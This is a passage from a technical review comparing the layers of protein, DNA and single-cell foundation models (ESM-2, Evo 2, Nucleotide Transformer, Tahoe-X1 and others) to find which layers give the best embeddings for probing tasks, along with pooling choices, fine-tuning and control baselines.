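For ESM-2, early exit improved on the last layer by up to 2.85 percentage points for enzyme reactions, 1.55 for biological process and 0.4 for location. It also skipped 10% to 17% of the layers' computation on average. These figures do not measure the gain from using one fixed layer. Early exit did not consistently beat the best single layer, but with early exit the user does not have to choose one. The gains for enzyme reactions and biological process are not directly comparable with the gain for location, because those two tasks allowed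 test proteins to be up to 95% similar to training proteins, compared with 30% for location.

Results for enzyme kinetics are less consistent. *KinForm* (2025) tested every layer of ESM C, ProtT5 and ESM-2 on two quantities: the turnover number, which measures how fast an enzyme works, and the Michaelis constant, the concentration of target molecule at which the enzyme reaches half its maximum speed. Intermediate layers often did best, but the best layer differed between the two quantities. With ProtT5, *KinForm* used layer 19 of 24 for the Michaelis constant. It used the last layer for turnover, to match an earlier method, because an intermediate layer was only marginally better.

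*Leveraging Protein Language Model Embeddings for Catalytic Turnover Prediction of Adenylate Kinase* (2025), another study of turnover, compared layers of Ankh-base, a 48-layer model, on versions of one enzyme from different organisms. Some intermediate layers equalled the last one, but none did better. The size of the vectors changed abruptly at the last layer. Before rescaling, the vectors from layers 31 to 47 were so large that training a neural predictor on them failed. A user who compares layers without rescaling could mistake such a failure for a lack of information.

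The last layer usually doesn't predict best, and melting temperature is the clearest exception. Melting temperature and the species task on the same proteins account for 15 of the 39 cases in which the last layer did best with linear probes. Bikias and colleagues also found that predictions of melting temperature kept improving with depth.

Joeres and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The proteins come from species that live at very different temperatures, so knowing a protein's species helps a lot in predicting its melting point. Species also differ in the amino acids they use, and a probe can detect these differences from the average of the starting vectors. With nearest-neighbour probes, scores on this dataset started relatively high, dropped sharply after the first 10% of depth, and rose again in deeper layers. Joeres and colleagues suggest that amino-acid identity becomes prominent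 again at the end because the model has to predict amino acids there. The result may therefore depend on how this dataset mixes species, and the pattern across layers could be different for melting temperature within a single species.

Bikias and colleagues explain the pattern by the diversity of the proteins, arguing that closely related variants need only early layers while varied proteins benefit from deeper ones. This fits the results for GFP and melting temperature, which are at opposite ends of the pattern, and the relatively deep peaks for fold and solubility. But diversity does not explain why the last layer was best in 8 of 13 models for melting temperature, in only one for solubility and in none for fold, since all three datasets contain thousands of unrelated proteins. Testing only five depths can miss a decline that begins after 75% depth.

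### Single residues

Residue-level tasks, which require no averaging, show a different pattern across layers. With linear probes, scores rose through nearly all layers in most models. The last layer was best in only 8 of the 30 pairs, but on secondary structure its median shortfall from the best layer was 0.004 or less. Hart and colleagues likewise found no meaningful gain from early exit for secondary structure, and Bikias and colleagues found that performance improved steadily with depth.

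Joeres and colleagues explain this by the similarity between the task and pretraining, since both use the model's vectors to predict something at each position. ProstT5 provides some support for this. It is a version of ProtT5 trained further to translate amino-acid sequences into strings of letters that describe the protein's three-dimensional structure, and back. This task is much closer to predicting secondary structure than filling in amino acids is, and ProstT5's last layer was its best for secondary structure with both probes. ProstT5 also had the highest secondary-structure scores of any model, 0.821 for three classes and 0.733 for eight. The same training may have reduced its accuracy elsewhere, since its best score for melting temperature was 0.643, compared with 0.835 for ProtT5.

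For some models and probes, the rise stops before the last layer. On three-class secondary structure, nearest-neighbour scores for ProGen2 Medium fell from 0.555 at the best layer to 0.386 at the last. A next-token model uses the last layer's vector at each position to predict the following residue, so its objective does not closely match every residue-level task, even though it makes a prediction at each position.

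The difference is larger for residues that bind small molecules. The median loss at the last layer was 0.014 with linear probes but 0.102 with nearest neighbours, where ESM C 300M fell from 0.466 to 0.267. A nearest-neighbour probe cannot give more weight to a few useful directions, as a linear probe can, so the last layer may still contain the binding signal among larger differences unrelated to binding.

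### Do complex properties come later?

An older account orders the layers by the complexity of what they represent. In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) searched protein models for secondary structure, which they treated as relatively simple, and for binding sites and contacts, which they treated as more complex. A contact is a pair of residues at least six positions apart in the sequence but within 8 ångströms of each other in the folded protein.

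They began with attention. The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, each of which assigns its own weights to the other tokens. If $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the weight that a head assigns to residue $j$ when it updates residue $i$, and $f(i,j)$ is 1 for pairs in contact and 0 for all others, the share of strong attention that falls on contacts is

$$p_\alpha(f) = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i,j} f(i,j)\,\mathbb{1}[\alpha_{i,j} > \theta]}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}[\alpha_{i,j} > \theta]}$$

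The sums run over all proteins $x$ and all pairs of residues. $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the weight exceeds the threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. Vig and colleagues set $\theta$ to 0.3. For binding sites, $f(i,j)$ is 1 when residue $j$ is part of a binding site.

In TapeBert, a 12-layer masked model, one head in the last layer placed 44.7% of its strong attention on contacts, although contacts make up only 1.3% of all pairs. Deeper layers attended more to contacts and binding sites, while attention to secondary structure was spread more evenly across layers.

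Vig and colleagues also trained linear probes on each layer's output. Secondary structure was readable in the lower layers, while binding sites and contacts became fully readable only in deeper ones. Information about contacts built up gradually across the layer outputs, but a probe on the attention weights detected it mainly in the last one or two layers. The same property can therefore have different layer profiles in one model, depending on whether the probe uses layer outputs or attention weights. Vig and colleagues note that their analyses show associations and do not establish what causes the model's behaviour.

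Joeres and colleagues did not find a fixed progression from simple to complex. They propose that the best layer lies deeper the more a task resembles pretraining. Part of their evidence comes from pairs of tasks on the same data, one of which they consider harder. If harder tasks needed more layers, their profiles should peak later. Instead, the two profiles were usually similar, as the average correlations between them show:

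| Pair of tasks | Linear probe | Nearest-neighbour probe |
|---|---|---|
| GFP: bright or dark, measured brightness | 0.681 | 0.992 |
| Melting temperature, species | 0.847 | 0.917 |
| Membrane or not, location in the cell | 0.978 | 0.947 |
| Secondary structure: 3 classes, 8 classes | 0.996 | 0.999 |

This is good evidence that finer labels alone do not move the best layer. It is weaker evidence about complexity in general, because the tasks in each pair are closely related. The bright-or-dark labels come directly from the measured brightness, and the eight classes of secondary structure subdivide the three. As with the label-free measures in Pythia, two curves can also correlate strongly without peaking at the same depth. The low figure for GFP with linear probes probably also reflects poor fits, since the nearest-neighbour profiles agree almost perfectly.

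The early peak for GFP brightness is stronger evidence against a simple-to-complex order. Brightness depends on how the whole protein folds and on the chemistry at its centre, yet early layers predicted it best. However, the GFP mutants all have nearly the same sequence, so telling bright mutants from dim ones may be much easier than predicting the brightness of an unfamiliar protein.

Joeres and colleagues therefore have good reason to reject a fixed order for choosing the best layer across tasks. Their results do not refute the order that Vig and colleagues found, because a property can become readable well before the layer where it is most readable. Suppose secondary structure reaches 95% of its highest score by layer 4 and binding sites only by layer 10. Secondary structure then becomes readable first, even if both peak at layer 12. Tenney and colleagues found a comparable gap in BERT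 between the layers that improved a probe most and the layers the probe weighted most heavily. Joeres and colleagues also did not test contacts, one of the two properties that came late in TapeBert.

Joeres and colleagues' explanation, based on how similar a task is to pretraining, works best for residue-level tasks. In a separate experiment, training ESM-2 150M on whole-protein tasks also made the profiles for those tasks rise towards the last layer. But similarity to pretraining does not explain why the last layer so often predicts melting temperature best, since that is a whole-protein task. Joeres and colleagues acknowledge that it also does not explain why other whole-protein tasks peak at different depths, since all of them seem equally unlike pretraining.

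### The best layer by type of task

The depths below are approximate because the studies used different models and probes. Unless the table names another study, each gain is the median difference in score between the best layer and the last layer, based on the scores from Joeres and colleagues.

| Type of task | Where the best layer lies | Gain over the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of GFP mutants | early | 0.07 to 0.31 with linear probes, 0.09 with nearest neighbours |
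| Other mutational scans | varies; most often the last layer in the 40 scans of Vieira and colleagues; level from 25% of depth on AAV and GB1 in Bikias and colleagues | 0.01 or less with linear probes, up to 0.07 with nearest neighbours |
| Stability of mainly designed proteins | early on average, but the last layer in 5 of 13 models with linear probes | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Solubility, membrane, location in the cell | before the last layer; relatively deep for solubility | 0.02 to 0.05 |
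| Fold and superfamily | before the last layer; relatively deep for fold | 0.05 to 0.07 with linear probes, 0.22 with nearest neighbours |
| Enzyme reactions, biological process | middle layers, according to Hart and colleagues | up to several percentage points |
| Enzyme turnover | no clear pattern | none in Ankh-base, marginal in ProtT5 |
| Melting temperature and species | the last layer in most models | none in the median model |
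| Secondary structure | at or near the last layer | less than 0.01 with linear probes, about 0.015 with nearest neighbours |
| Residues that bind small molecules | late, but usually before the last layer | 0.01 with linear probes, 0.10 with nearest neighbours |

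## Do models of DNA and single cells show the same pattern?

In DNA and single-cell models too, a layer before the last often gives the best features, but the evidence is more limited than for proteins. In DNA models, the best layer tends to be late in the network, and pooling and fine-tuning can matter far more than the choice of layer. For single cells, the evidence comes mainly from one study of two models, and several of its layer profiles are too flat to show which layer is best.

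### Ten layers of the Nucleotide Transformer

In *Nucleotide Transformer*, Dalla-Torre, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) introduced the model and compared layers in four versions of it, two with 500 million parameters and two with 2.5 billion. They probed each version on 18 tasks, which involved recognising promoters (where the copying of a gene into RNA begins), enhancers (stretches of DNA that raise a gene's activity), splice sites, and chemical marks on histones, the proteins that DNA wraps around. For each task, they took embeddings from ten arbitrarily chosen layers and fitted either a logistic regression or a small neural network.

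The best layer depended on both the model and the task, and the last layer never gave the highest score. This is more surprising if it holds for all 72 pairs of model and task than if it holds only for the highest score on each of the 18 tasks. If ten layers were equally good, the last would be expected to score highest in about seven of the 72 pairs. It would be expected to have the highest score on about two of the 18 tasks, and would have it on none of them roughly 15% of the time.

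The largest difference between the best and worst layers that Dalla-Torre and colleagues mention is 38%, for sorting enhancers by type. The worst layer may be one of the first, so this figure doesn't show how much a user loses by taking the last layer instead of the best one.

They also published profiles for another task, distinguishing five kinds of region: coding sequence, introns, the untranslated region at each end of a gene, and the DNA between genes. The table gives the accuracy of the two larger models, which have 32 layers each. One was trained on DNA from 850 species and the other on 3,202 human genomes.

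| Layer | Trained on 850 species | Trained on human genomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 13 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 17 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 21 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 25 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 29 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

In the multispecies model, accuracy rises until layer 13, at a relative depth of 0.39, and then hardly changes, so any layer from 13 to 29 would work for this task. In the human-genome model, accuracy peaks at layer 13, but only by 0.02. Neither profile includes the last three layers, where accuracy could drop more sharply.

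Fine-tuning helped more consistently than probing. Dalla-Torre and colleagues compared both with a convolutional network trained from scratch on each task. The best probes matched or beat this network on 13 of the 18 tasks, and the fine-tuned models did so on all 18. Fine-tuning left the original weights frozen and learned only a few scaling factors in every layer, about 0.1% of the parameters. Dalla-Torre and colleagues suspect that these factors emphasise the layers most useful for the task. If so, fine-tuning partly selects the layers automatically. It was also faster than thorough probing, which required a search over layers, probes and settings.

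### Which block of Evo 2 to read

Evo 2's developers recommend in their software documentation using embeddings from intermediate layers rather than the last one. But they used different layers for different purposes, and other groups have made their own choices. The table lists the layers each group used. Evo 2's layers are called blocks and are numbered from 0. The version with 7 billion parameters has 32 blocks, and the version with 40 billion has 50.

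| Use | Version | Block | Relative depth | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variants of the gene BRCA1 | 40 billion | 20 | 0.41 | best score on the test variants |
| Variants of the gene BRCA1 | 7 billion | 27 | 0.87 | best score |
| Exons | 7 billion | 26 | 0.84 | best accuracy on validation species |
| GUANinE benchmark | 7 billion | 26 | 0.84 | best across tasks |
| Biosecurity screening | 7 billion | 26 | 0.84 | precedent |
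| Example code in the package | 7 billion | 28 | 0.90 | none given |

The entries for BRCA1 and exons come from Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. On the same task, the best block is in the middle third of the network in the larger version of Evo 2, but near the end in the smaller version. The versions also differ in how much data they were trained on, so size may not be the cause. A relative depth that works for one version may not work for the other, even though Csordás and colleagues found that layers at equal relative depth matched best in text models.

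Brixi and colleagues trained an exon classifier, a probe that predicts whether a single nucleotide lies in an exon, a part of a gene that stays in the RNA after splicing. They used the vector of the last nucleotide in the input, which can carry information from the whole sequence before it. To include the sequence after it, they also ran the opposite strand through the model and joined the two vectors. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99 on eight species left out of its training. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

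They used the same method to choose layer 24 of 32 for the 2.5-billion-parameter Nucleotide Transformer and block 3 of 32 for Evo 1, the predecessor of Evo 2. Evo 1 was trained on the genomes of bacteria, archaea and their viruses, where introns are rare, so training was unlikely to produce deep features for exons. These choices are rough, because the validation set contained only about nine species with 150 positions each, and differences of a percentage point or two between layers could be due to chance.

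*Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) also found that early layers of Evo were the safest choice. It compared all 32 layers by task performance and by the size and spread of their vectors, found that they deteriorated after layer 11, and used layer 10. If this was Evo 1, as the name suggests, the useful layers end at very different depths in Evo 1 and Evo 2.

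The strongest support for block 26 in the smaller Evo 2 comes from outside the model's development team. *GUANinE v1.1 reveals complementarity of supervised and genomic language models* found that this block performed best across the benchmark's tasks. Blocks 25 and 27 rarely scored higher on the development data, and the paper attributes those cases to overfitting. Performance dropped sharply in deeper blocks, which did not happen in any of the other DNA models tested. The benchmark's developers deleted these deeper blocks to save memory. Deleting them can't change block 26's output, so it doesn't test what they contribute to the model's own predictions.

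Counting the papers that use block 26 would overstate how often anyone has compared it with other blocks, because not every paper chose it independently. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) chose it because earlier work had found interpretable features there with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a layer's vectors into simpler components. Brixi and colleagues had picked block 26 for the autoencoder after a preliminary analysis.

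The block number also doesn't fully specify which activations a user reads. For BRCA1, Brixi and colleagues took the rescaled copy of the residual stream that enters each block. The sparse autoencoder uses the stream after the block. The example code reads the output of the last step in the feed-forward part, before the model adds it to the stream. Odonnat and colleagues found in text models that changing where in a block activations are read can matter more than changing the layer, so results for "block 26" and "block 28" may not be directly comparable.

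### Finding one changed nucleotide

Pooling is a bigger problem for DNA than for proteins because the sequences are longer. A mutation in GFP changes one of 238 tokens, but Brixi and colleagues classified BRCA1 variants from windows of 8,192 nucleotides. Harmful variants of this gene greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. The task was to separate variants that disable the gene from the rest:

1. They ran each window through the 40-billion-parameter model twice, with the usual nucleotide and with the variant.
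2. They averaged each block's vectors over the whole window.
3. They joined the two averages and trained a small neural network on them, separately for each block.

Block 20 gave the best AUROC, 0.92. The researchers then kept this block and changed the pooling, averaging over narrower windows around the variant and adding the same stretch read from the opposite strand. With a 128-nucleotide window, the AUROC rose to 0.95.

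The improvement makes sense because Evo 2 is a next-token model, so a variant cannot change the vectors of the nucleotides before it. When the variant sits at the centre of the window, these are about half of the vectors. Many of the later vectors are thousands of nucleotides away and may barely change, and a narrow window leaves out most of them. Reading the opposite strand reverses the order, so nucleotides that came before the variant now come after it and their vectors can change.

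Brixi and colleagues chose the block, and apparently the window too, by its score on the 779 test variants, which makes both scores slightly optimistic. About 165 of those variants should disable the gene if such variants are as common in the test set as in the full dataset, so the standard error of an AUROC of 0.92 is about 0.015. Some of the other 49 blocks may therefore be as good as block 20.

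Goodfire, an interpretability company, also changed the pooling when it built a much larger classifier, EVEE, on frozen embeddings from Evo 2. *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* reports an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 variants from ClinVar, a database of variants and their clinical effects. The classifier uses the difference between the embeddings with and without the variant. It records which features vary together across the sequence instead of averaging the embeddings. The accompanying preprint, *EVEE*, identifies the model as the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2.

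Goodfire does not name the layer or compare layers in its announcement, so the high score isn't evidence for any particular depth. In a related tool for protein variants, Goodfire reads ESM C 6B at layer 80, the last one, again with covariance pooling, so it did not need an intermediate layer for that tool.

Even a full comparison of single layers would not show which layer matters most to a classifier that combines them. In *Representative vs. Load-bearing Layers*, Cho, Kim and Kim found that in both Evo 2 and a newer Nucleotide Transformer, the layer that best identified harmful variants by itself was not the layer that a classifier using all layers depended on most.

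### Promoters and splice sites

The most detailed comparison of frozen and fine-tuned DNA models shows how small the effect of layer choice can be. Datta, Shatabda and Rahman (2026), in *Frozen but Not Always Accessible*, asked on which tasks frozen features are enough. They expressed the result as recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score with frozen features}}{\text{score after fine-tuning}}$$

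The table gives the average recovery on three promoter tasks and three splice-site tasks. HyenaDNA is a very small model (436,000 parameters) that uses long convolutions instead of attention. GENERATOR-v2 (1.2 billion parameters) and Omni-DNA (116 million) are newer next-token models.

| Model | Promoters | Splice sites |
|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 98% | 60% |
| Nucleotide Transformer, 500 million | 95% | 80% |
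| GENERATOR-v2 | 100% | 88% |
| Omni-DNA | 98% | 72% |

A donor splice site marks the start of an intron, and an acceptor splice site marks its end. Labeling a sequence as donor, acceptor or neither is the hardest of the three tasks, and recovery on it ranged from 46% for Omni-DNA to 79% for GENERATOR-v2.

Datta and colleagues attribute the contrast to how local the signal is. Promoters differ from other DNA in their overall composition, which averaging preserves, whereas a splice site depends on a few nucleotides at exact positions. This explanation fits the two groups of tasks well. It also means that a high score on promoters may owe little to what the model learned, since counting short runs of nucleotides might do nearly as well.

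Other results fit the explanation less well. HyenaDNA's recovery ranged from 40% to 95% on ten histone tasks, so some of them were harder for frozen features than splice sites were. Identifying harmful variants in ClinVar also depends on small changes at exact positions, but the results were mixed. With frozen features, HyenaDNA scored only 0.55, while DNABERT-2 scored 0.73, close to its 0.74 after fine-tuning. For this task, Datta and colleagues gave the probe the difference between the embeddings with and without the variant, which removes most of the shared context. The splice-site probe had no reference sequence to subtract.

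Recovery is also an imperfect measure because most of the fine-tuned scores came from other publications, which used different training procedures. Datta and colleagues therefore ran a matched comparison on DNABERT-2, with the same data, pooling and classifier in both conditions. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights. The scores for promoters and splice sites are F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and the others are Matthews correlations. All scores are multiplied by 100.

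| Task | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Promoters, all | 94.78 | 97.15 |
| Promoters with a TATA box | 93.38 | 95.96 |
| Splice sites, three classes | 49.57 | 95.27 |
| Enhancers | 59.52 | 54.10 |
| Histone H3 | 70.99 | 78.95 |

On splice sites, frozen features reach only 52% of the fine-tuned score even with the procedure matched, so differences in procedure do not explain the gap. But frozen features did better than fine-tuning on enhancers.

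### What another layer adds for splice sites

Datta and colleagues tested whether an earlier layer of the 24-layer Nucleotide Transformer could close the gap on the three-class splice task. They trained a small neural network on each layer's output, using five random seeds.

| Layer | Relative depth | Accuracy | F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.43 | 0.625 ± 0.019 | 0.507 ± 0.013 | 0.441 ± 0.032 |
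| 20 | 0.83 | 0.639 ± 0.022 | 0.527 ± 0.028 | 0.449 ± 0.029 |
| 24 (last) | 1 | about 0.60 | about 0.52 | about 0.36 to 0.47 |

They conclude that splice information is more accessible in intermediate layers than in the last one. Both intermediate layers in the table have higher accuracy than the last layer. But the better of the two, layer 20, is well beyond the middle third of the model. Its lead over layer 11 is smaller than the error ranges, which overlap on all three measures.

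The lead over the last layer is also uncertain. By F1, the measure that Datta and colleagues use for splice tasks elsewhere, the last layer is within 0.01 of layer 20 and slightly ahead of layer 11. The last layer's error range for Matthews correlation includes the averages of layers 11 and 20. The error ranges are probably too narrow, because they cover only the randomness in training the probe and leave out the variation between samples of test sequences.

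Changing the pooling had a much larger effect. Using the last layer's vector for the start marker, the same model reached an F1 of 0.687 on this task, about 0.17 above the last layer's score in the layer test. No layer in that test came close. The start marker also gave this model its best result on many other tasks, even though the ESM-2 documentation advises against using it in ESM-2. Datta and colleagues picked the pooling method by its test score, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gain. When they chose the method for HyenaDNA on separate validation data, HyenaDNA's score on the task barely changed.

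In the published benchmark, fine-tuning the Nucleotide Transformer raises the F1 to 0.983. Moving from the last layer to the best one adds about 0.01, better pooling adds about 0.17, and fine-tuning adds a further 0.30. For this task, searching only over layers misses nearly all of the possible improvement.

### Developing blood cells

Users of single-cell models usually want to compare whole cells. *Intermediate Layers Encode Optimal Biological Representations in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Civale, Semeraro and colleagues, 2026) compares the layers of two models, Tahoe-X1 (24 layers, 1.3 billion parameters) and scFoundation (12 layers, 100 million parameters).

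Their first task was to put developing human blood cells in order. Measuring a cell's gene activity destroys it, so biologists cannot follow one cell over time. They instead collect cells at many stages and estimate how far each has progressed, a quantity called pseudotime. For every layer, Civale and colleagues linked each cell to the 15 cells with the most similar embeddings and computed pseudotime by following these links. They then measured the rank correlation between pseudotime and a reference ordering. Like the nearest-neighbour probes used on proteins, this method requires no probe training.

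In the full table of results, Tahoe-X1 did best at layer 16, with a correlation of 0.763, compared with 0.584 at the last layer. This is the 31% improvement reported in the paper's abstract. All layers from 14 to 19 scored higher than the last, so the improvement doesn't depend on a single layer. After layer 16, the correlation fell to 0.472 at layer 21, then partly recovered.

The paper is inconsistent about where this peak is. The main text puts it at layer 19, but in the table the peak is at layer 16, and layer 19 has a correlation of only 0.610. The paper also gives the peak's depth as 60%, which matches neither layer on the scale used here (0.65 for layer 16 and 0.78 for layer 19). The table is probably right, because its values for layer 16 and the last layer reproduce the 31%. The difference matters because layer 16 is just inside the middle third and layer 19 is well outside it.

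scFoundation gave its best result at layer 11, the next-to-last, with 0.594 against 0.524 at the last. Civale and colleagues describe its curve as largely rising with depth, but the correlation falls from 0.268 at layer 5 to 0.122 at layer 7 and then jumps to 0.551 at layer 8. Neighbouring layers usually have very similar embeddings, so a jump of this size may come partly from the measure. A few changed links between cells can redirect the path that pseudotime follows and reorder many cells at once.

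The exact peak should be treated cautiously for other reasons too. The reference pseudotime was computed with the same kind of algorithm, so a high correlation means agreement with another estimate, not with measured time. Civale and colleagues call the optimum in Tahoe-X1 stable, but they tested only one set of cells. They also note that every correlation is highly significant, but this shows only that each differs from zero, not that two layers differ from each other.

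### Does the best layer move by 96 percentage points?

The paper's most striking claim is about perturbations, experiments that reduce the activity of one gene and measure how the others respond. The experiments used T cells, a type of immune cell, from one human donor, either resting or stimulated for 8 or 48 hours. In each state, Civale and colleagues kept the 100 perturbations with the most cells.

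They tested whether perturbations with similar biological effects also lie close together in a layer. For each perturbation they computed the change in every gene's activity, and separately the average embedding of the affected cells. They compared every pair of perturbations in both ways, which gave two tables of similarities, $S^{\text{bio}}$ from gene activity and $S^{(\ell)}$ from the embeddings at layer $\ell$. A layer's score is the rank correlation between the two tables, with each of the 4,950 pairs counted once:

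$$\rho^{(\ell)} = \operatorname{corr}\left(\operatorname{vec}(S^{\text{bio}}),\ \operatorname{vec}(S^{(\ell)})\right)$$

In Tahoe-X1, the best layer was layer 1 for resting cells (0% relative depth), layer 4 after 8 hours (13%) and layer 23 after 48 hours (96%). Civale and colleagues conclude that the best depth shifts with the state of the cell, and that users should choose the layer accordingly.

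The positions are correct, but some of them mean little because the scores are so close. After 8 hours, layer 4 scored 0.444 and layer 24, the last, scored 0.437. If the last layer had scored 0.008 higher, the best depth would have moved from 13% to 100%. After 48 hours, layer 23 scored 0.536 and the last layer scored 0.535. It is more informative to list all the layers that score nearly as well as the best one, so the last column gives those within 0.02 of the best score, calculated from the published tables.

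| Model and cell state | Best layer | Score at best layer | Score at last layer | Layers within 0.02 of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tahoe-X1, resting | 1 | 0.368 | 0.311 | 1 to 9 |
| Tahoe-X1, 8 hours | 4 | 0.444 | 0.437 | 1 to 15 and 22 to 24 |
| Tahoe-X1, 48 hours | 23 | 0.536 | 0.535 | 8 to 24 |
| scFoundation, resting | 10 | 0.329 | 0.309 | 7 to 12 |
| scFoundation, 8 hours | 12 | 0.398 | 0.398 | 8 to 12 |
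| scFoundation, 48 hours | 6 | 0.498 | 0.478 | 3 and 5 to 12 |

For Tahoe-X1, layers 8 and 9 appear in all three ranges. A user who always chose layer 9 would lose at most 0.016 in any cell state, even though the best layer varies across almost the whole network. For scFoundation, a user who always chose layer 10 would lose at most 0.010. The advice to choose a layer for each cell state therefore helps very little on these data.

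The threshold of 0.02 is arbitrary, and the paper gives no error ranges from which to choose a better one. The scores are less precise than the large number of pairs suggests, because each perturbation appears in 99 pairs. But all layers were scored on the same perturbations, so some of the noise cancels when two layers are compared. Recalculating the scores on many random subsets of the perturbations would show which differences between layers are consistent across subsets.

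The curves do show one clear difference between cell states. Deeper processing seems to have lowered Tahoe-X1's score in resting cells and raised it in stimulated ones. In resting cells, the score fell from 0.368 at layer 1 to 0.286 at layer 20, then recovered slightly. After 48 hours of stimulation, it rose from 0.447 at layer 1 to 0.519 at layer 8, then stayed almost level.

Civale and colleagues suggest that perturbations of resting cells cause simple shifts in gene activity, which the first layer can already represent. But in scFoundation the first layer was the worst for resting cells, at 0.215, and scores rose until layer 10. The first layer's advantage in Tahoe-X1 may therefore come from how that model encodes its input rather than from the biology of resting cells. The choice of perturbations could also contribute, because the 100 perturbations with the most cells may target different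 genes in each state. Comparing the same genes across all three states would remove that difference. Scoring the raw gene activities would show whether even the first layer improves on its input.

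## How much of a layer's score comes from what the model learned?

A probe can score well at a layer even if pretraining contributed little. The input sequence alone predicts some properties, and even a network with random weights can make the input easier for a probe to use, as Alain and Bengio found with handwritten digits. A layer profile combines these effects with what the model learned. To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers compare the score with controls that leave out pretraining or the whole network, or that test the probe itself.

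### Five controls

| Control | What it keeps | What it means if the control scores as well |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot encoding | the amino acid or nucleotide at each position | the task needs no pretrained network |
| k-mer counts | how often each short subsequence occurs, but not where | local composition is enough |
| Randomly initialised copy | the architecture, tokens and pooling | pretraining added nothing that improves this score |
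| Copy with shuffled weights | the same, plus the overall distribution of the trained weights | pretraining may have helped only by giving the weights a sensible scale |
| Control task | the trained layer and the probe, but with random labels | the probe can memorise labels without learning the property |

One-hot features suit mutants of one protein, because position 50 is the same place in every sequence. Position 50 has no fixed meaning across unrelated proteins, so counts of k-mers, which are runs of $k$ letters, are often a fairer baseline. For example, the 2-mer counts for ATGATG are 2 for AT, 2 for TG and 1 for GA. DNA has $4^k$ possible k-mers, which is 4,096 when $k$ is 6.

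A random copy of a model can still predict some protein properties because it applies the same function to every input. Similar sequences therefore usually get similar vectors, and related proteins often share properties. *Diffusion Sequence Models for Enhanced Protein Representation and Generation* (2025) therefore uses a randomised ESM-2 with 35 million parameters to estimate how much basic sequence similarity can predict. A shuffled copy contains the trained weights in random order, so it keeps their typical size but loses their arrangement.

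Each layer needs its own control, because probe scores also vary across the layers of a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on BERT with probes on randomised copies, layer by layer. It argues for measuring how far the trained model outscores the copy, since a comparison with random guessing also gives the model credit for structure that was already in the input. In a test of how well Pythia-160M represents spatial location, the trained model's advantage was slight but became statistically clear by the final layers.

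### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always be a preposition, for instance. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as

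$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested ELMo, a text model from 2018 with two layers that take context into account. On the first, a linear probe labelled 97.2% of words correctly and reached 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network reached 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's extra 0.1 points on the real task may therefore come from its greater capacity rather than from the layer.

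Ranking the two layers by selectivity also reversed their order. The table gives the results for linear probes. In the first row, ELMo's word vectors pass through an untrained network instead of its trained layers.

| Layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

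Layer 1 is slightly more accurate than layer 2, which is barely more accurate than the untrained network. But layer 2 is the most selective by more than five points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 rely more on word identity, which is easier to read close to the input. An early peak in a protein model could arise the same way if the probe uses amino-acid identity.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a layer genuinely encodes a property. But even the untrained network had a selectivity of 20.6, so a large positive value does not show that the layers learned anything from context. Testing that requires comparing the trained network with the untrained one.

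*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task gives it only one label, so the best model for the task is one that only memorises each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be described using a layer's vectors. This measure reflects both the probe's accuracy and how difficult that accuracy is to achieve.

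The original design would not transfer well to single residues in proteins. A probe would have to memorise only 20 labels, one for each amino acid, rather than labels for many thousands of English words. It could do so at any layer where amino-acid identity is still readable, so the control would mainly measure how readable that identity is. Assigning random labels to longer subsequences would be closer to the original design.

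### Which protein tasks benefit from pretraining?

*Feature Reuse and Scaling* (Li, Amini and colleagues, 2024) applied the one-hot, random-copy and shuffled-weight controls to protein models in a study of 370 experiments. It followed a 2022 workshop paper, *Pretrained protein language model transfer learning*, which found that middle layers can be as effective as later ones. That is a weaker claim than saying middle layers are better, because it would also hold if every layer performed equally well.

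Li and colleagues tested two families of masked-token models: the ESM transformers that preceded ESM-2, and CARP, which uses convolutions instead of attention. For each of ten tasks, they fitted a linear model to every layer. They counted a task as improving with depth if the rank correlation between layer number and score exceeded 0.9. They also tested whether larger models and later training checkpoints did better.

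The table shows scores for the last layer of ESM-1b (33 layers, 650 million parameters) and for its controls. Scores are accuracies for secondary structure and location, and rank correlations for the other tasks. The two columns on the right give the correlation between depth and score for ESM-1b and for the largest CARP model, which has 56 layers.

| Task | Pretrained | One-hot | Random copy | Shuffled copy | Depth, ESM | Depth, CARP |
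|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
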